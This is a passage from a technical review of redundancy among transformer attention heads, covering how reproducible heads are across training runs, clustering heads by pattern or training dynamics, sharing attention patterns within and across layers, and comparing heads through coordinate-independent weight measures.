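where $h'$ ranges over the heads in the same layer of run $n$, and $\bar{s}$ is the cosine similarity of the two flattened attention patterns, averaged over 100 prompts. A score near 1 means that almost every run produced a head with nearly the same pattern. The researchers also measured how similar each head was, on average, to the other heads in its own layer.

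Middle-layer heads were the least reproducible and the least similar to other heads in their layer. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was 40–80% of the way through the network. When matches could come from any layer, most heads still matched a head at a similar depth, though the matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out.

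These two findings about middle layers are partly the same. If all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, each will have a close match in any run where the layer turns out similarly, whereas if all eight differ, each match depends on the other run having produced that particular head. Comparing the best match with the average match would help separate the two effects.

The exact values also depend on prompt length. Bali and colleagues varied it from 5 to 50 tokens and found that stability fell sharply as prompts became longer, especially in the middle layers. Part of the drop may occur only because the forced first row and any attention sink inflate the scores on short prompts and have less influence on longer ones.

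Still, the results for BERT are broadly similar. Using measures that compare whole attention patterns, Bian and colleagues found that heads within the same layer were most alike in the first and last layers. Their pruning method also kept some middle-layer heads at almost every pruning rate. A search for heads with similar attention patterns will probably find most of them near the start and end of a network.

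The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, also changed how reproducible the heads were. Switching from Adam to AdamW, a variant that shrinks large weights separately, made heads considerably more stable in the deeper models, though these models predicted about equally well with either optimiser. Two models that perform almost equally well can therefore differ in how many of their heads have counterparts in other models.

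Bali and colleagues also removed heads one at a time to test whether the more reproducible ones mattered more for prediction. In later layers, the less reproducible heads tended to matter more, although the correlations were small and noisy.

Heads at quite different depths can end up in the same cluster. Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied the 72 heads of a small image model from the DINOv2 family. For each head, they recorded the largest attention weight from the model's summary token to any patch in each of 50,000 images, then correlated these values between heads. Spectral clustering with two groups mostly separated heads in the first eight layers from those in the last four, but it placed a few late heads in the early group.

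The researchers call such heads functionally analogous, which is a stronger claim than their measure supports. The largest weight shows how strongly a head concentrates on one patch, but not which patch. Two heads' largest weights could correlate perfectly even if the heads attended to different patches in every image.

### Heads that develop alike

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, clustered heads by how they changed during training. Their model had about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads each, with no feed-forward layers. At many points in training, they estimated each head's refined local learning coefficient, a measure of its complexity.

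To define it, hold the rest of the model fixed and consider small changes to the weights of one head. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings that change the model's loss, its average prediction error, by less than $t$. The coefficient is

$$\lambda=-\lim_{t\to 0}\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}.$$

For small $t$, halving the permitted change in loss shrinks the volume by a factor of about $2^\lambda$. The higher the coefficient, the more precisely the head's weights must be set, because fewer nearby settings work almost as well. Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient from the average rise in loss under random changes to the weights. They trust the estimates to rank heads correctly but can't guarantee the exact values.

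Each head has a curve showing its coefficient during training. K-means clustering of these curves produced groups that matched the types found by a separate analysis of the heads' behaviour. These types include heads that attend to the previous token, heads that attend to the current token, and induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what came after it. The largest group consists of "multigram" heads, which help to predict common sequences of tokens.

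The researchers chose the number of clusters by eye. The silhouette score and two similar measures did not work well, probably because each layer had only eight curves. With two clusters, the second layer's heads divide into two induction heads and six multigram heads. With more clusters, the multigram heads split into pairs, and eventually the two induction heads separate.

Other evidence supports separating the two induction heads. By the end of training, their coefficients were almost identical on general text, but one head's was clearly higher on code. When Wang and colleagues removed that head, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters. A coarse clustering would group the two heads as duplicates even though they appear to have specialised in different material.

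Three further training runs suggest that such pairs can arise by chance. Counting the original run, two of the four each produced two induction heads and two previous-token heads, while the other two produced only one of each. All four runs used the same architecture and training procedure, so the second head of either kind was not necessary.

Similar curves are weaker evidence of duplication than similar attention patterns. Of the six multigram heads in the second layer, two specialise in matching brackets and four handle more ordinary sequences, yet all six are grouped together when the heads are divided into only two clusters.

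### Profiles that recur across models

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, looked for recurring groups of attention heads in 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete abstract sequences such as AAABAAA, where the next element is B, with words in place of the letters. The researchers measured how each head distributed attention from the prompt's final token over the seven visible elements.

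They averaged each head's attention over 25 examples of each of eight sequence types and rescaled it to sum to 1. They then subtracted each position's average across the eight types, which left a profile of 56 numbers for each head. The subtraction removes any constant preference for a position, such as the last element, so two heads cannot match just because both attend to recent tokens.

Pinier and colleagues clustered the 20 heads in each model whose outputs best matched brain recordings of people doing the same task. In Llama-3.1-70B, a large model from Meta, nine heads had what they call a novelty profile, attending mainly to the element that occurs only once. Seven had a repetition profile, emphasising repeated elements. The remaining four formed a less distinctive cluster.

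To check whether the profiles recur, they clustered the heads of each model separately, using average linkage and a cut-off of 0.50 on 1 minus the correlation. Each model's 20 heads formed between 3 and 13 clusters. Among the three largest clusters in each model, a novelty-like profile appeared in all 17 models and a repetition-like profile in 13. Most of the models belong to the Llama or Qwen families, so the results are not 17 independent tests.

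The profiles were more consistent than the membership of the clusters. Pinier and colleagues also selected heads directly, by their correlation with the average profiles from Llama-3.1-70B, and compared these sets with the independent clusters. The overlap (shared heads divided by all distinct heads in the two sets) averaged about 0.74 for both profiles. For each profile, the two sets were identical in only 4 of the 17 models.

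A correlation of 0.50 is also a loose standard. On average, 47% of all heads in a model met it for the novelty profile, too many for the label to identify duplicates. The profile did not indicate which heads mattered, either. Removing the 800 most novelty-like of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B reduced accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%. Yet the heads that contributed most to correct answers also tended to attend to the unique element when it was the answer, so heads can attend to the same place but differ greatly in importance.

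### How the choice of text changes the groups

All of these clusters depend on the texts that the researchers ran through the model. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining a head on a broad sample of text and applies it to Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Its examples show how misleading a narrow sample can be.

Earlier work had identified one head as part of a mechanism for tracking line width. On a newline token, it attends to the previous newline. Luger and colleagues found that on broader text it also connects the pieces of long words and the two pieces of a year such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". This head would resemble other heads that track newlines on documents with fixed line widths, but on a history book it might resemble heads that join the pieces of numbers. K-means or hierarchical clustering would have to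 put it in one group, which would depend on the mixture of texts.

One remedy is to cluster a head's individual uses before clustering whole heads. Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along their main directions of variation, using the token pairs where its outputs were strongest. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in each plot. They treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, since a visible separation may not affect what the head does. Mixed behaviour may be fairly common. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) describes patterns that combine attention to nearby tokens with strong attention to a few fixed ones, which hints that some heads do several things.

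A narrow sample can also make a general head look specialised. Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 helps select the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in ordinary text was a multiple-choice question. It seems to have the broader role of finding earlier content that the model is about to repeat. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, and Luger and colleagues think it probably has a single behaviour.

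A match between two heads on artificial prompts can also be weak evidence that they are similar elsewhere. The same researchers wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to a country, though one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. In ordinary text, this behaviour was much harder to recognise and explained only part of what the head did with places.

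This result and the stability that Bian and colleagues found across tasks can both be true. A correlation over more than 10,000 pairs mostly reflects large differences, such as those between early and late layers, so it can remain high while the closest pairs change. Claims about duplicates are about those closest pairs. The two induction heads studied by Wang and colleagues would pass a similarity test on general text but fail one on code, so a candidate pair needs checking on several kinds of text, at several lengths, before anyone tries to replace one head with the other in an experiment.

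## Making several heads share one attention pattern

If two heads have duplicate attention patterns, a model can compute one pattern, use it for both heads and predict text as well as before. Several research groups have tested this, mostly to reduce computing costs. Each head keeps its own value and output weights, so the test compares only where the heads attend. Sharing one pattern between Left and Right, the toy heads that have the same pattern but write to different coordinates, would leave the model's output unchanged, although neither head can replace the other.

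### The error from a borrowed pattern

Head $i$ normally adds $A_i X W_{OV,i}$ to the residual stream. If it borrows the pattern of head $j$ and keeps its own values, it adds $A_j X W_{OV,i}$ instead. The difference is

$$E_i=(A_i-A_j)\,X\,W_{OV,i}.$$

To see what determines the size of this error, take the rows $p$ and $q$ of the two patterns for the same token. Let $u_k$ be the vector that head $i$ would write if it gave all its attention to token $k$. The error in this row is $\sum_k (p_k-q_k)\,u_k$. Both rows sum to 1, so when head $i$ switches from $p$ to $q$, some tokens lose exactly as much attention as others gain. That amount is the total variation between the rows, so

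$$e=\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\,\big(\bar u_{\text{lost}}-\bar u_{\text{gained}}\big),$$

where $\bar u_{\text{lost}}$ is the average vector of the tokens that lose attention, weighted by how much each one loses, and $\bar u_{\text{gained}}$ is the same for the tokens that gain it.

A large difference between patterns is harmless if attention moves between tokens with the same $u_k$, such as two copies of a word that carry the same vector, but even a small difference can cause a large error if the vectors differ. Heads A and B from the sink example have the rows (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), with a correlation of 0.98. If the sink's vector is zero, head A writes $0.1u_2$ with its own pattern and $0.1u_3$ with B's. If $u_2$ and $u_3$ are perpendicular and have equal length, the error is 1.41 times as long as head A's original output. Similarly, a head that gives 95% of its attention to the sink and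 5% to one other token will write twice as much if it uses a pattern that splits 90 to 10.

The formula covers one head's output. The effect on predictions also depends on the later layers, whose patterns change when their inputs do. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that, in a simplified transformer with two linear layers, if the layers' patterns differ by at most $\epsilon$ on every input, some model that reuses the first layer's pattern has an output error that grows only in proportion to $\epsilon$. But the constant of proportionality can be large, so a small $\epsilon$ does not guarantee a small error.

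Sharing can also succeed because the pattern has little effect on the model's performance. In *DeepViT*, a 2021 study of deep vision transformers, using the same queries and keys in the last 15 blocks barely reduced accuracy, but the patterns in the deep blocks were already nearly uniform. Two useful controls are therefore to give the head uniform attention, and to give it a fixed pattern averaged over many texts, as in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026). If either works as well as the shared pattern, the success of sharing is poor evidence that the two heads respond to a text in the same way.

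### Sharing within a layer

Agarwal, Acun and colleagues (2024), in *CHAI*, made heads share attention patterns in language models without retraining them. Their starting example was one layer of LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 32 heads per layer. On one sentence, the heads' attention scores fell into three clusters, with correlations above 0.95 within each. Heads 12 and 26 formed one cluster, heads 20 and 25 another, and the remaining heads the third. Averaged over 1,024 samples of web text, correlations between heads were very low in the first layer and rose towards the last. In BERT, by contrast, Bian and colleagues had found strong similarity in the first layer too.

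CHAI, short for Clustered Head Attention, works in three steps:

1. Once for each model, the researchers run the 1,024 samples through it and cluster the heads of every layer, trying different numbers of clusters. They plot the clustering error, which is the sum of squared distances from each head to its nearest cluster, and choose the number at which the error levels off. Early layers get many clusters and late layers few.
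2. For each new text, the model runs all its heads normally on the first five tokens. K-means then uses the attention scores to assign the heads to clusters.
3. For the rest of the text, the model computes queries and keys for only one head in each cluster. The others use that head's pattern with their own values.

The number of clusters is fixed after the first step, but the heads in each cluster can differ between texts. Agarwal and colleagues found that heads seldom changed cluster after the fifth token. They also tested a static version, which assigns heads to clusters using the web samples and keeps those assignments for every text.

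These are the accuracies for LLaMA-7B, in percent. PIQA tests physical common sense, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, the two ARC tests consist of science questions, and BoolQ of yes-or-no questions.

| Test | Separate patterns | CHAI | Static version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 79.8 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| HellaSwag | 76.1 | 72.9 | 71.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.5 | 47.0 | 43.8 |
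| ARC-Easy | 72.8 | 73.1 | 70.3 |
| BoolQ | 76.0 | 76.1 | 75.2 |

On the larger models LLaMA-33B and OPT-66B, CHAI never lost more than 0.6 points. The static version did worse on every test in all three models, which suggests that the best way to group heads depends on the text.

A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it need not recompute them. CHAI reduced the size of this store by up to 21.4% in LLaMA-7B. It discards only keys, which take up half the space, so it must have discarded about 43% of them. Roughly two heads in five were therefore using another head's pattern, and the model still answered most questions correctly without retraining.

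This is good evidence that many heads in LLaMA-7B don't need their own pattern on these tests, but it is less clear that they were duplicates in an interesting sense. Agarwal and colleagues note that several heads in the model attend to the first token, and heads A and B show that a shared sink alone can push a correlation above 0.95. The clusters were also very uneven, and in layer 18 one or two of them usually contained most of the heads. If these large clusters consist mainly of inactive heads that attend mainly to the first token, sharing a pattern would naturally have little effect on performance. Repeating the clustering without the first token would help test this.

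In a further experiment, the heads in each cluster shared their values as well as their queries and keys. Accuracy fell from 47.0% to 41.3% on ARC-Challenge and from 77.8% to 61.9% on PIQA. Guessing would give 50% on PIQA, which offers two answers per question, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Heads that could share a pattern with little harm were evidently moving different information, as Left and Right do.

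But the size of the drop probably exaggerates the difference. Copying one head's value vectors into another presumably leaves the second head's output projection in place, so its effective OV matrix becomes $W_{V,j}W_{O,i}$. Because each head can express its values in its own coordinates, this product may be meaningless even if the two heads have identical OV matrices. A fairer test would align the coordinates first or copy the head's full output.

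### Sharing only the choice of tokens

On long texts, a head often gives most of its attention to a small fraction of the tokens. A model can save time by ignoring the other tokens if it can find the important ones without computing the whole attention pattern. In *ProxyAttn*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) asked whether one head could find the important tokens for all the other heads.

The researchers first looked at Llama-3.1-8B, a later Meta model with 32 heads per layer, on a text of about 8,000 tokens. They took the 1,024 tokens to which one head attended most and measured how much of another head's attention fell on the same tokens. The share was very high in every layer they show except the first. The heads differed mainly in how concentrated their attention was. Substantial overlap remained after they removed the sink tokens and rescaled the other weights, so a common sink can't fully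 explain the overlap.

Such overlap is much weaker than having the same pattern. For example, the rows (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0) have the same top three tokens, but turning one into the other would require moving 60% of the attention.

ProxyAttn uses only this weaker property. It averages the queries and keys of a group of heads into a proxy head, which need not resemble any single head in the model. ProxyAttn then divides the text into blocks and ranks them by the highest attention weight the proxy gives to any token pair it checks. Each real head gets its own budget, an estimate of how many blocks it needs to cover, for instance, 95% of its attention. The head takes that many blocks from the top of the shared ranking and computes attention within them using its own queries, keys and values.

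In Llama-3.1-8B, one proxy was enough for all 32 heads. On RULER, a set of artificial tasks with texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, the model averaged 90.2, compared with 89.5 for full attention, while skipping 69% of the attention computation. Qwen2.5-7B needed about four proxies. It scored 87.3, compared with 87.9 for full attention, and skipped 61% of the computation.

Qwen2.5-7B uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. It has 28 query heads and only four sets of keys, so four proxies means one for each set. The method therefore did not do well in this model when it had to combine heads with different keys. Wang and colleagues suspect that the high number of queries per key is responsible. A single proxy also served all 64 heads per layer in Llama-3.1-70B, but the RULER score on the longest texts fell from 65.0 to 62.2.

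In the Llama experiment, one proxy could be used to select blocks for 32 heads, but not to set how much attention each token in those blocks should get. The heads also used different numbers of blocks, and when every head got the same number, performance fell faster as the model skipped more of the text. The researchers applied the method only while the model processed the prompt, and used full attention to generate the answer.

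*Kascade* (Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared the weak and strong forms of sharing more directly, this time between layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 256 most important tokens for layer 16 captured 99% of the attention that layers 17 and 18 gave to their own top 256. Sharing only the list of tokens preserved accuracy well, but the paper reports that sharing the full attention weights reduced it.

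Even the lists of selected tokens can differ considerably without much harm. In a 69-billion-parameter model described in *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), neighbouring layers agreed on only about 57% of the tokens they selected, but one layer's selection still covered about 93% of the other's attention. The layers must therefore disagree mostly on tokens with little weight. A low weight does not always mean a small effect, as the example of heads A and B shows, but tokens on which two layers disagree usually have less influence than those on which they agree.

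### Sharing between layers

Sharing an attention pattern between layers requires choosing which heads to pair. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the fifth head in one layer need not resemble the fifth in the next.

To compare two layers, Bhojanapalli and colleagues matched each head to the most similar head in the other layer. Their similarity score is 1 minus the total variation, averaged over all rows and 10,000 inputs. In two BERT models and an image model, adjacent layers were the most alike. In a BERT model with 24 layers of 16 heads, the best-matched head in a layer typically had a similarity of about 0.8 to its partner in the previous layer. About three quarters of the heads scored 0.6 or more, and the worst-matched head scored below 0.5.

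The researchers describe these similarities as high, but at a score of 0.8 the patterns still differ in where they place a fifth of the attention, and at 0.6 they differ in where they place two fifths. Whether such differences matter depends on the values, according to the error formula.

They also asked whether the architecture makes heads similar before any training. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the raw scores, before the softmax, that two heads with independent random weights of mean zero give to the same pair of tokens. Expanding the square gives

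$$\mathbb{E}\big[(S_1-S_2)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}[S_1^2]+\mathbb{E}[S_2^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[S_1S_2]=2\,\mathbb{E}[S_1^2].$$

The last term disappears because the heads are independent and their scores average zero. The scores of two random heads therefore differ by more than their own typical size, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that random heads should have low similarity.

The lemma is correct, but it does not establish this conclusion. It applies to scores before the softmax, and untrained heads tend to have nearly uniform patterns after the softmax. For instance, if the scores have a typical size of 0.1, the similarity between untrained heads would be about 0.94, higher than that of the best-matched trained heads.

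A second experiment better supports the idea that language itself makes attention patterns similar. It compared two six-layer models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on random data. The Wikipedia model's patterns were more similar across layers on both Wikipedia text and random input. The similarity therefore seems to come largely from what a model has learned rather than from the input used to measure it.

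In *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models*, Mu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether layers in trained language models can share attention. They first compared how the last token of a prompt distributes its attention in each layer. Averaged over all heads in a layer, these distributions mostly had a Jensen-Shannon divergence below 0.05 between adjacent layers. The divergence stayed at around 0.05 in Llama-3-8B when they left out the first token, and was much larger between two unrelated sentences of the same length.

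Individual heads vary a good deal around this average. When the researchers compared heads with the same index in adjacent layers of Llama-3-8B, the mean divergence was about 0.2, no better than for randomly paired heads. Matching each head to its closest counterpart reduced it to less than 0.1 in most layers. Some of this reduction comes just from choosing the best of 32 candidates. Even so, the results show that the first obstacle to sharing is finding which heads to pair. The Kascade experiments support this conclusion. Passing token lists between heads with the same index gave the worst results of the three methods tried, and matching similar heads gave the most reliable ones.

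The second obstacle is that early layers are sensitive to small changes in attention. Mu and colleagues altered two adjacent layers of Llama-3-8B at a time, without retraining. They either gave each head the pattern of the head with the same index in an earlier layer, or made attention uniform over all tokens. Even copied patterns could make performance collapse in early layers, whereas uniform attention did little damage in late ones. A 2024 version of the paper also reports that, as the altered pair moved deeper, performance recovered at an earlier layer with copied patterns than with uniform ones, so the copied patterns preserved something useful.

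The uniform control changes the interpretation of the results for late layers. If a layer works nearly as well with uniform attention, successful sharing there does not show that its heads duplicate those of the previous layer.

How many layers tolerate a change also depends on the task. To keep 90% of the original performance, the model needed its own attention in the early layers for PIQA, in roughly the first half for MMLU, and in most layers for GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems. Testing sharing on easy multiple-choice questions, as was done for CHAI, may therefore miss damage that would appear in longer reasoning.

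With direct sharing in 17 of its 32 layers, Llama-3-8B kept on average only 47% of its performance across 12 tests. Its score on yes-or-no questions fell only from 81.1% to 75.7%, but its score on GSM8K fell from 51.7% to 1.7%. The setup was harsh because it paired heads by index and because 15 of the layers were consecutive, so each passed the same patterns to the next. The result shows that sharing this way fails, but not how well each head would work with the pattern of the head most similar to it.

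### What training can recover

If a model is trained further after several heads are made to share one attention pattern, a head can adjust its values to the shared pattern, other heads can take over some of its function, and later layers can adapt to the new outputs. If performance recovers, the model can work with fewer distinct patterns, but the original heads may still have needed different ones.

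Mu and colleagues developed a method called LISA, which addresses both obstacles by training a small number of new weights. A small neural network takes the scores of all heads in the previous layer and combines them into scores for the current layer's heads. A reduced set of queries and keys, with 20 numbers per head instead of 128, supplies a correction. The researchers trained only these additions, on 4.2 billion tokens, partly to reproduce the attention scores of the original model. They also trained a version with direct sharing, adding the same number of trainable weights through LoRA, a standard method for cheap fine-tuning. Both versions shared patterns in the same 17 layers of Llama-3-8B:

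| Version | Further training | Average performance kept | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 100% | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| Direct sharing | No | 47% | 24.0% | 1.7% |
| Direct sharing with LoRA | Yes | 68% | 49.1% | 25.9% |
| LISA | Yes | 97% | 61.2% | 45.9% |

When the researchers extended LISA to 27 layers, the average fell to 88% and the GSM8K score to 31.8%.

In a separate experiment with 21 shared layers and a shorter training run, performance depended heavily on pairing the heads. Direct sharing scored 0% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers. Training the network that combines heads raised the score to 46.5%. The correction alone gave 0.6%, and both together gave 56.8%.

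LISA's network can mix several heads, and a mixture may reproduce a pattern that no single head has. For example, if one head attends to the previous token and another to the first token, a suitable combination can attend to both. LISA's good results therefore do not show that every head has a duplicate in the layer before. The same caution applies to *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026), which approximates the patterns in one language model by weighted sums of those in another. Its method recomputes the first few layers normally, which is consistent with Mu and colleagues' finding that early layers are sensitive.

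Layers can also share attention patterns from the start of training. Mu and colleagues trained small 12-layer models on 10 billion tokens and found no overall drop in performance when eight of the layers reused patterns directly from other layers. But the tests could hardly have detected a drop, because even the ordinary model scored only 29% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, and 52% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%.

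Bhojanapalli and colleagues provide stronger evidence with their Reuse Transformers. In these models, the first layer computes all its attention patterns, and chosen heads in later layers copy theirs from the layer before. The copying heads have their own values but no queries or keys. The models are trained this way from the start, so similar heads don't need to be matched.

In a 12-layer BERT model, the researchers had all 12 heads in six of the layers copy their attention patterns. The model predicted hidden words correctly 68.97% of the time, compared with 68.91% for ordinary BERT. After fine-tuning, both models scored 85.3% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On a question-answering test, the model with copied patterns scored 78.7 and ordinary BERT scored 79.5. Results for a 24-layer BERT model, for machine translation and for T5, a model that turns one text into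 another, were also close to or slightly better than those of ordinary models. Most scores improved further when the researchers used the saved weights to add a layer or two.

These models show that BERT can learn its task about as well with roughly half as many attention patterns. The heads in their sharing layers never had separate patterns, so we cannot infer from these models whether the heads of an ordinary BERT model are interchangeable.

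Similarity between layers in an ordinary model did not reliably predict which architecture would tolerate copying best. The image model's patterns were more similar across layers than the BERT models' were, yet its accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.6% when all 12 heads in six of its layers copied their patterns. The 12-layer BERT model lost almost nothing in the same arrangement. When only half the heads copied, over ten layers, the image model reached 84.3%. Two models are too few for a general rule, but the image model seems to have benefited from a few new patterns in each layer.

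## Comparing and merging heads by their weights

Comparing the weights of two heads could show whether they are copies on every text, provided the comparison accounts for the fact that many different sets of weights produce the same head.

### Rewriting a head without changing it

A head's values reach the rest of the model only through its output projection, so their coordinates are arbitrary. For any invertible matrix $M$, one can change the weights to

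$$W_V' = W_V M, \qquad W_O' = M^{-1} W_O.$$

The head output stays the same, because $M$ and $M^{-1}$ cancel in the product $W_V M M^{-1} W_O$.

This change can make an exact copy look unrelated to the original. Suppose a head's values have two numbers each, and its copy uses a quarter turn,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A token with the value (3, 1) in the original head has the value (−1, 3) in the copy. The cosine similarity between the two values is 0 for this token and every other. The two value matrices, flattened into lists, also have a cosine similarity of 0. In a head of width 64, rotating each of the 32 coordinate pairs by a quarter turn has the same effect. If $M$ reverses every sign, the cosine similarity is −1.

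A low cosine between two heads' raw weights or cached values is therefore no evidence that the heads differ. The problem mostly affects low scores, since two heads whose raw weights are all equal are the same.

Queries and keys have the same freedom in a model like GPT-2, where $W_Q$ can become $W_Q M$ if $W_K$ becomes $W_K (M^{-1})^\top$. Most recent language models allow much less because they use rotary position encoding. This method splits a query or key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between positions $m$ and $n$, before scaling, is then

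$$x_m W_Q R_{m-n} W_K^\top x_n^\top,$$

where $x_m$ and $x_n$ are the tokens' vectors and $R_{m-n}$ contains the rotations for their distance. After a change of coordinates, the middle of this formula becomes $M R_{m-n} M^{-1}$, so $M$ has no effect only if it commutes with the rotations.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under rotary encoding, a head's queries and keys can be transformed without changing its function only by rotating each pair of coordinates by its own angle and scaling it by its own factor. For a head of width 128, that leaves 128 adjustable numbers on the query-key side, compared with 16,384 on the value-output side. Rotating every pair by a quarter turn is still permitted, so even under rotary encoding an exact functional copy of a head can have keys that are perpendicular to the original's on every token.

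For models without rotary encoding, *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran et al., 2024) proves that reordering the heads and changing their coordinates are in general the only ways to rewrite an attention layer without changing its output. The theorem assumes that all weight matrices have full rank and that all heads have different QK matrices. The second condition excludes heads that split one head's work, such as two heads with the same QK matrix and the OV matrices $\alpha W_{OV}$ and $(1-\alpha)W_{OV}$. The theorem concerns exact equality, so it does not rule out close copies in trained models.

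### Quantities that do not depend on coordinates

One way around the problem is to compare the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, in which the arbitrary coordinates cancel. The other is to compare the subspaces of the residual stream that the heads read from or write to. In GPT-2 small, where the residual stream has 768 dimensions, a head of width 64 reads its values from a subspace of at most 64 dimensions and ignores anything perpendicular to it. Changing the head's internal coordinates changes its weights but not this subspace.

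| What is compared | Independent of a head's coordinates? | What the comparison omits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights or cached values | No | |
| OV matrices | Yes | Where the heads attend |
| QK matrices | Yes, but incomplete under rotary encoding | What the heads move |
| Subspaces read or written | Yes | How strongly the heads use each direction, and which input leads to which output |

The QK matrix is incomplete under rotary encoding because it describes only a token's attention to itself, where the distance is zero. Suppose a head of width 2 has query and key weights that are both the identity matrix. Doubling the first query coordinate and halving the second, while halving the first key coordinate and doubling the second, leaves $W_{QK}$ unchanged. But at a distance where the encoding makes a quarter turn, the nonzero entries of the matrix that determines the score change from −1 and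 1 to −4 and 0.25. A full comparison has to include $W_Q R_k W_K^\top$ for every distance $k$.

Li and Shen use the products to match heads between two separately trained models. For each possible pair, they add the squared difference between the QK matrices to the squared difference between the OV matrices, then find the one-to-one matching with the smallest total. Because separately trained models also use different coordinates for the residual stream, they first estimate a rotation from one model's stream to the other's. Heads within one model share a residual stream, so comparing them does not require this step.

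Left and Right, the toy heads with identical attention patterns but different output projections, show how product and subspace comparisons work. Both read the first coordinate of the residual stream, so their read subspaces are the same. Left writes to the first coordinate and Right to the second, so their write subspaces are perpendicular and their OV matrices have a cosine similarity of 0.

But two heads can read from and write to the same subspaces and still differ. If one head copies coordinate 1 to coordinate 3 and coordinate 2 to coordinate 4, while another copies 1 to 4 and 2 to 3, their OV matrices again have a cosine of 0.

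Products have a limitation too, because the usual matrix norm treats all directions in the residual stream as equally common. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that vectors in real transformers point in some directions more often than others. Two heads could therefore have quite different OV matrices but write nearly the same output on real text, if the matrices differ mainly in directions that rarely occur there.

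### Measuring the overlap between subspaces

Two subspaces can meet at several angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Two planes in three-dimensional space always share a line, so their first principal angle is 0, and the second is the angle at which they cross.

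Yamagiwa and colleagues combine these angles in the projection kernel. For two subspaces of dimension $m$ with principal angles $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$,

$$\mathrm{PK}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i=\|U^\top U'\|^2,$$

where the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces. The score is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and $m$ for identical ones. If the subspaces share $k$ dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular, it is exactly $k$.

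Random subspaces also overlap somewhat. In 768 dimensions, a random unit vector has on average 64/768 of its squared length inside a given subspace of 64 dimensions. A second subspace has 64 such vectors, so the expected score is

$$\frac{64^2}{768}\approx 5.3$$

out of 64. The variance formula that Yamagiwa and colleagues derive gives a standard deviation of only about 0.11, so a score of 6 would already be very unusual for random subspaces.

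Yamagiwa and colleagues compared queries with queries, keys with keys, values with values and outputs with outputs in GPT-2 small, and found an average score of 7.65. This is far above chance but only 12% of the maximum, so a pair of heads can easily exceed the random baseline without being close to a copy. They also advise caution in using this baseline for significance tests, because even the most random-looking comparisons between trained weights had a different spread from the theoretical distribution.

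### Which heads have overlapping weights

To test whether overlap in weights reflects function, the researchers used 36 heads in GPT-2 small that belong to known types. They calculated how often a random pair of heads of the same type had a higher projection kernel score than a random pair that did not share a type. A value of 0.5 means the kernel is uninformative, and 1 means it separates the pairs perfectly.

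| Type of head | Queries | Keys | Values | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction (6 heads) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Previous-token (10) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Backup name-mover (8) | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Duplicate-token (3) | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

The induction heads have very similar key subspaces but less distinctive value subspaces, as one would expect of heads that attend to the same kind of token but copy different information from it. Duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, are barely recognisable from their weights, but there are only three of these heads, so the figures come from just three pairs.

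The backup name-movers are the eight heads that take over when the main heads for completing "Mary and John" sentences are missing. The output subspaces of two backup name-movers usually overlap less than those of other pairs of heads. This may be partly because the backups are in the last three layers, and output overlap generally falls with depth in GPT-2 small. Even so, searching for similar output subspaces would be a poor way to find these particular backups.

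The projection kernel scored an average of 0.81 across seven types of head and all four kinds of weights. That score is less impressive than it looks because pairs of the same type are rare among the 10,296 possible pairs. For example, only 15 are pairs of induction heads. On a stricter metric, based on how many of the highest-scoring pairs are correct, the average was just 0.047 out of 1. Some of the apparent errors may be real matches, because 108 heads had no label. In two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, the projection kernel was again the best of five similarity measures on the stricter metric, but not always on the first one.

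### Heads that feed each other

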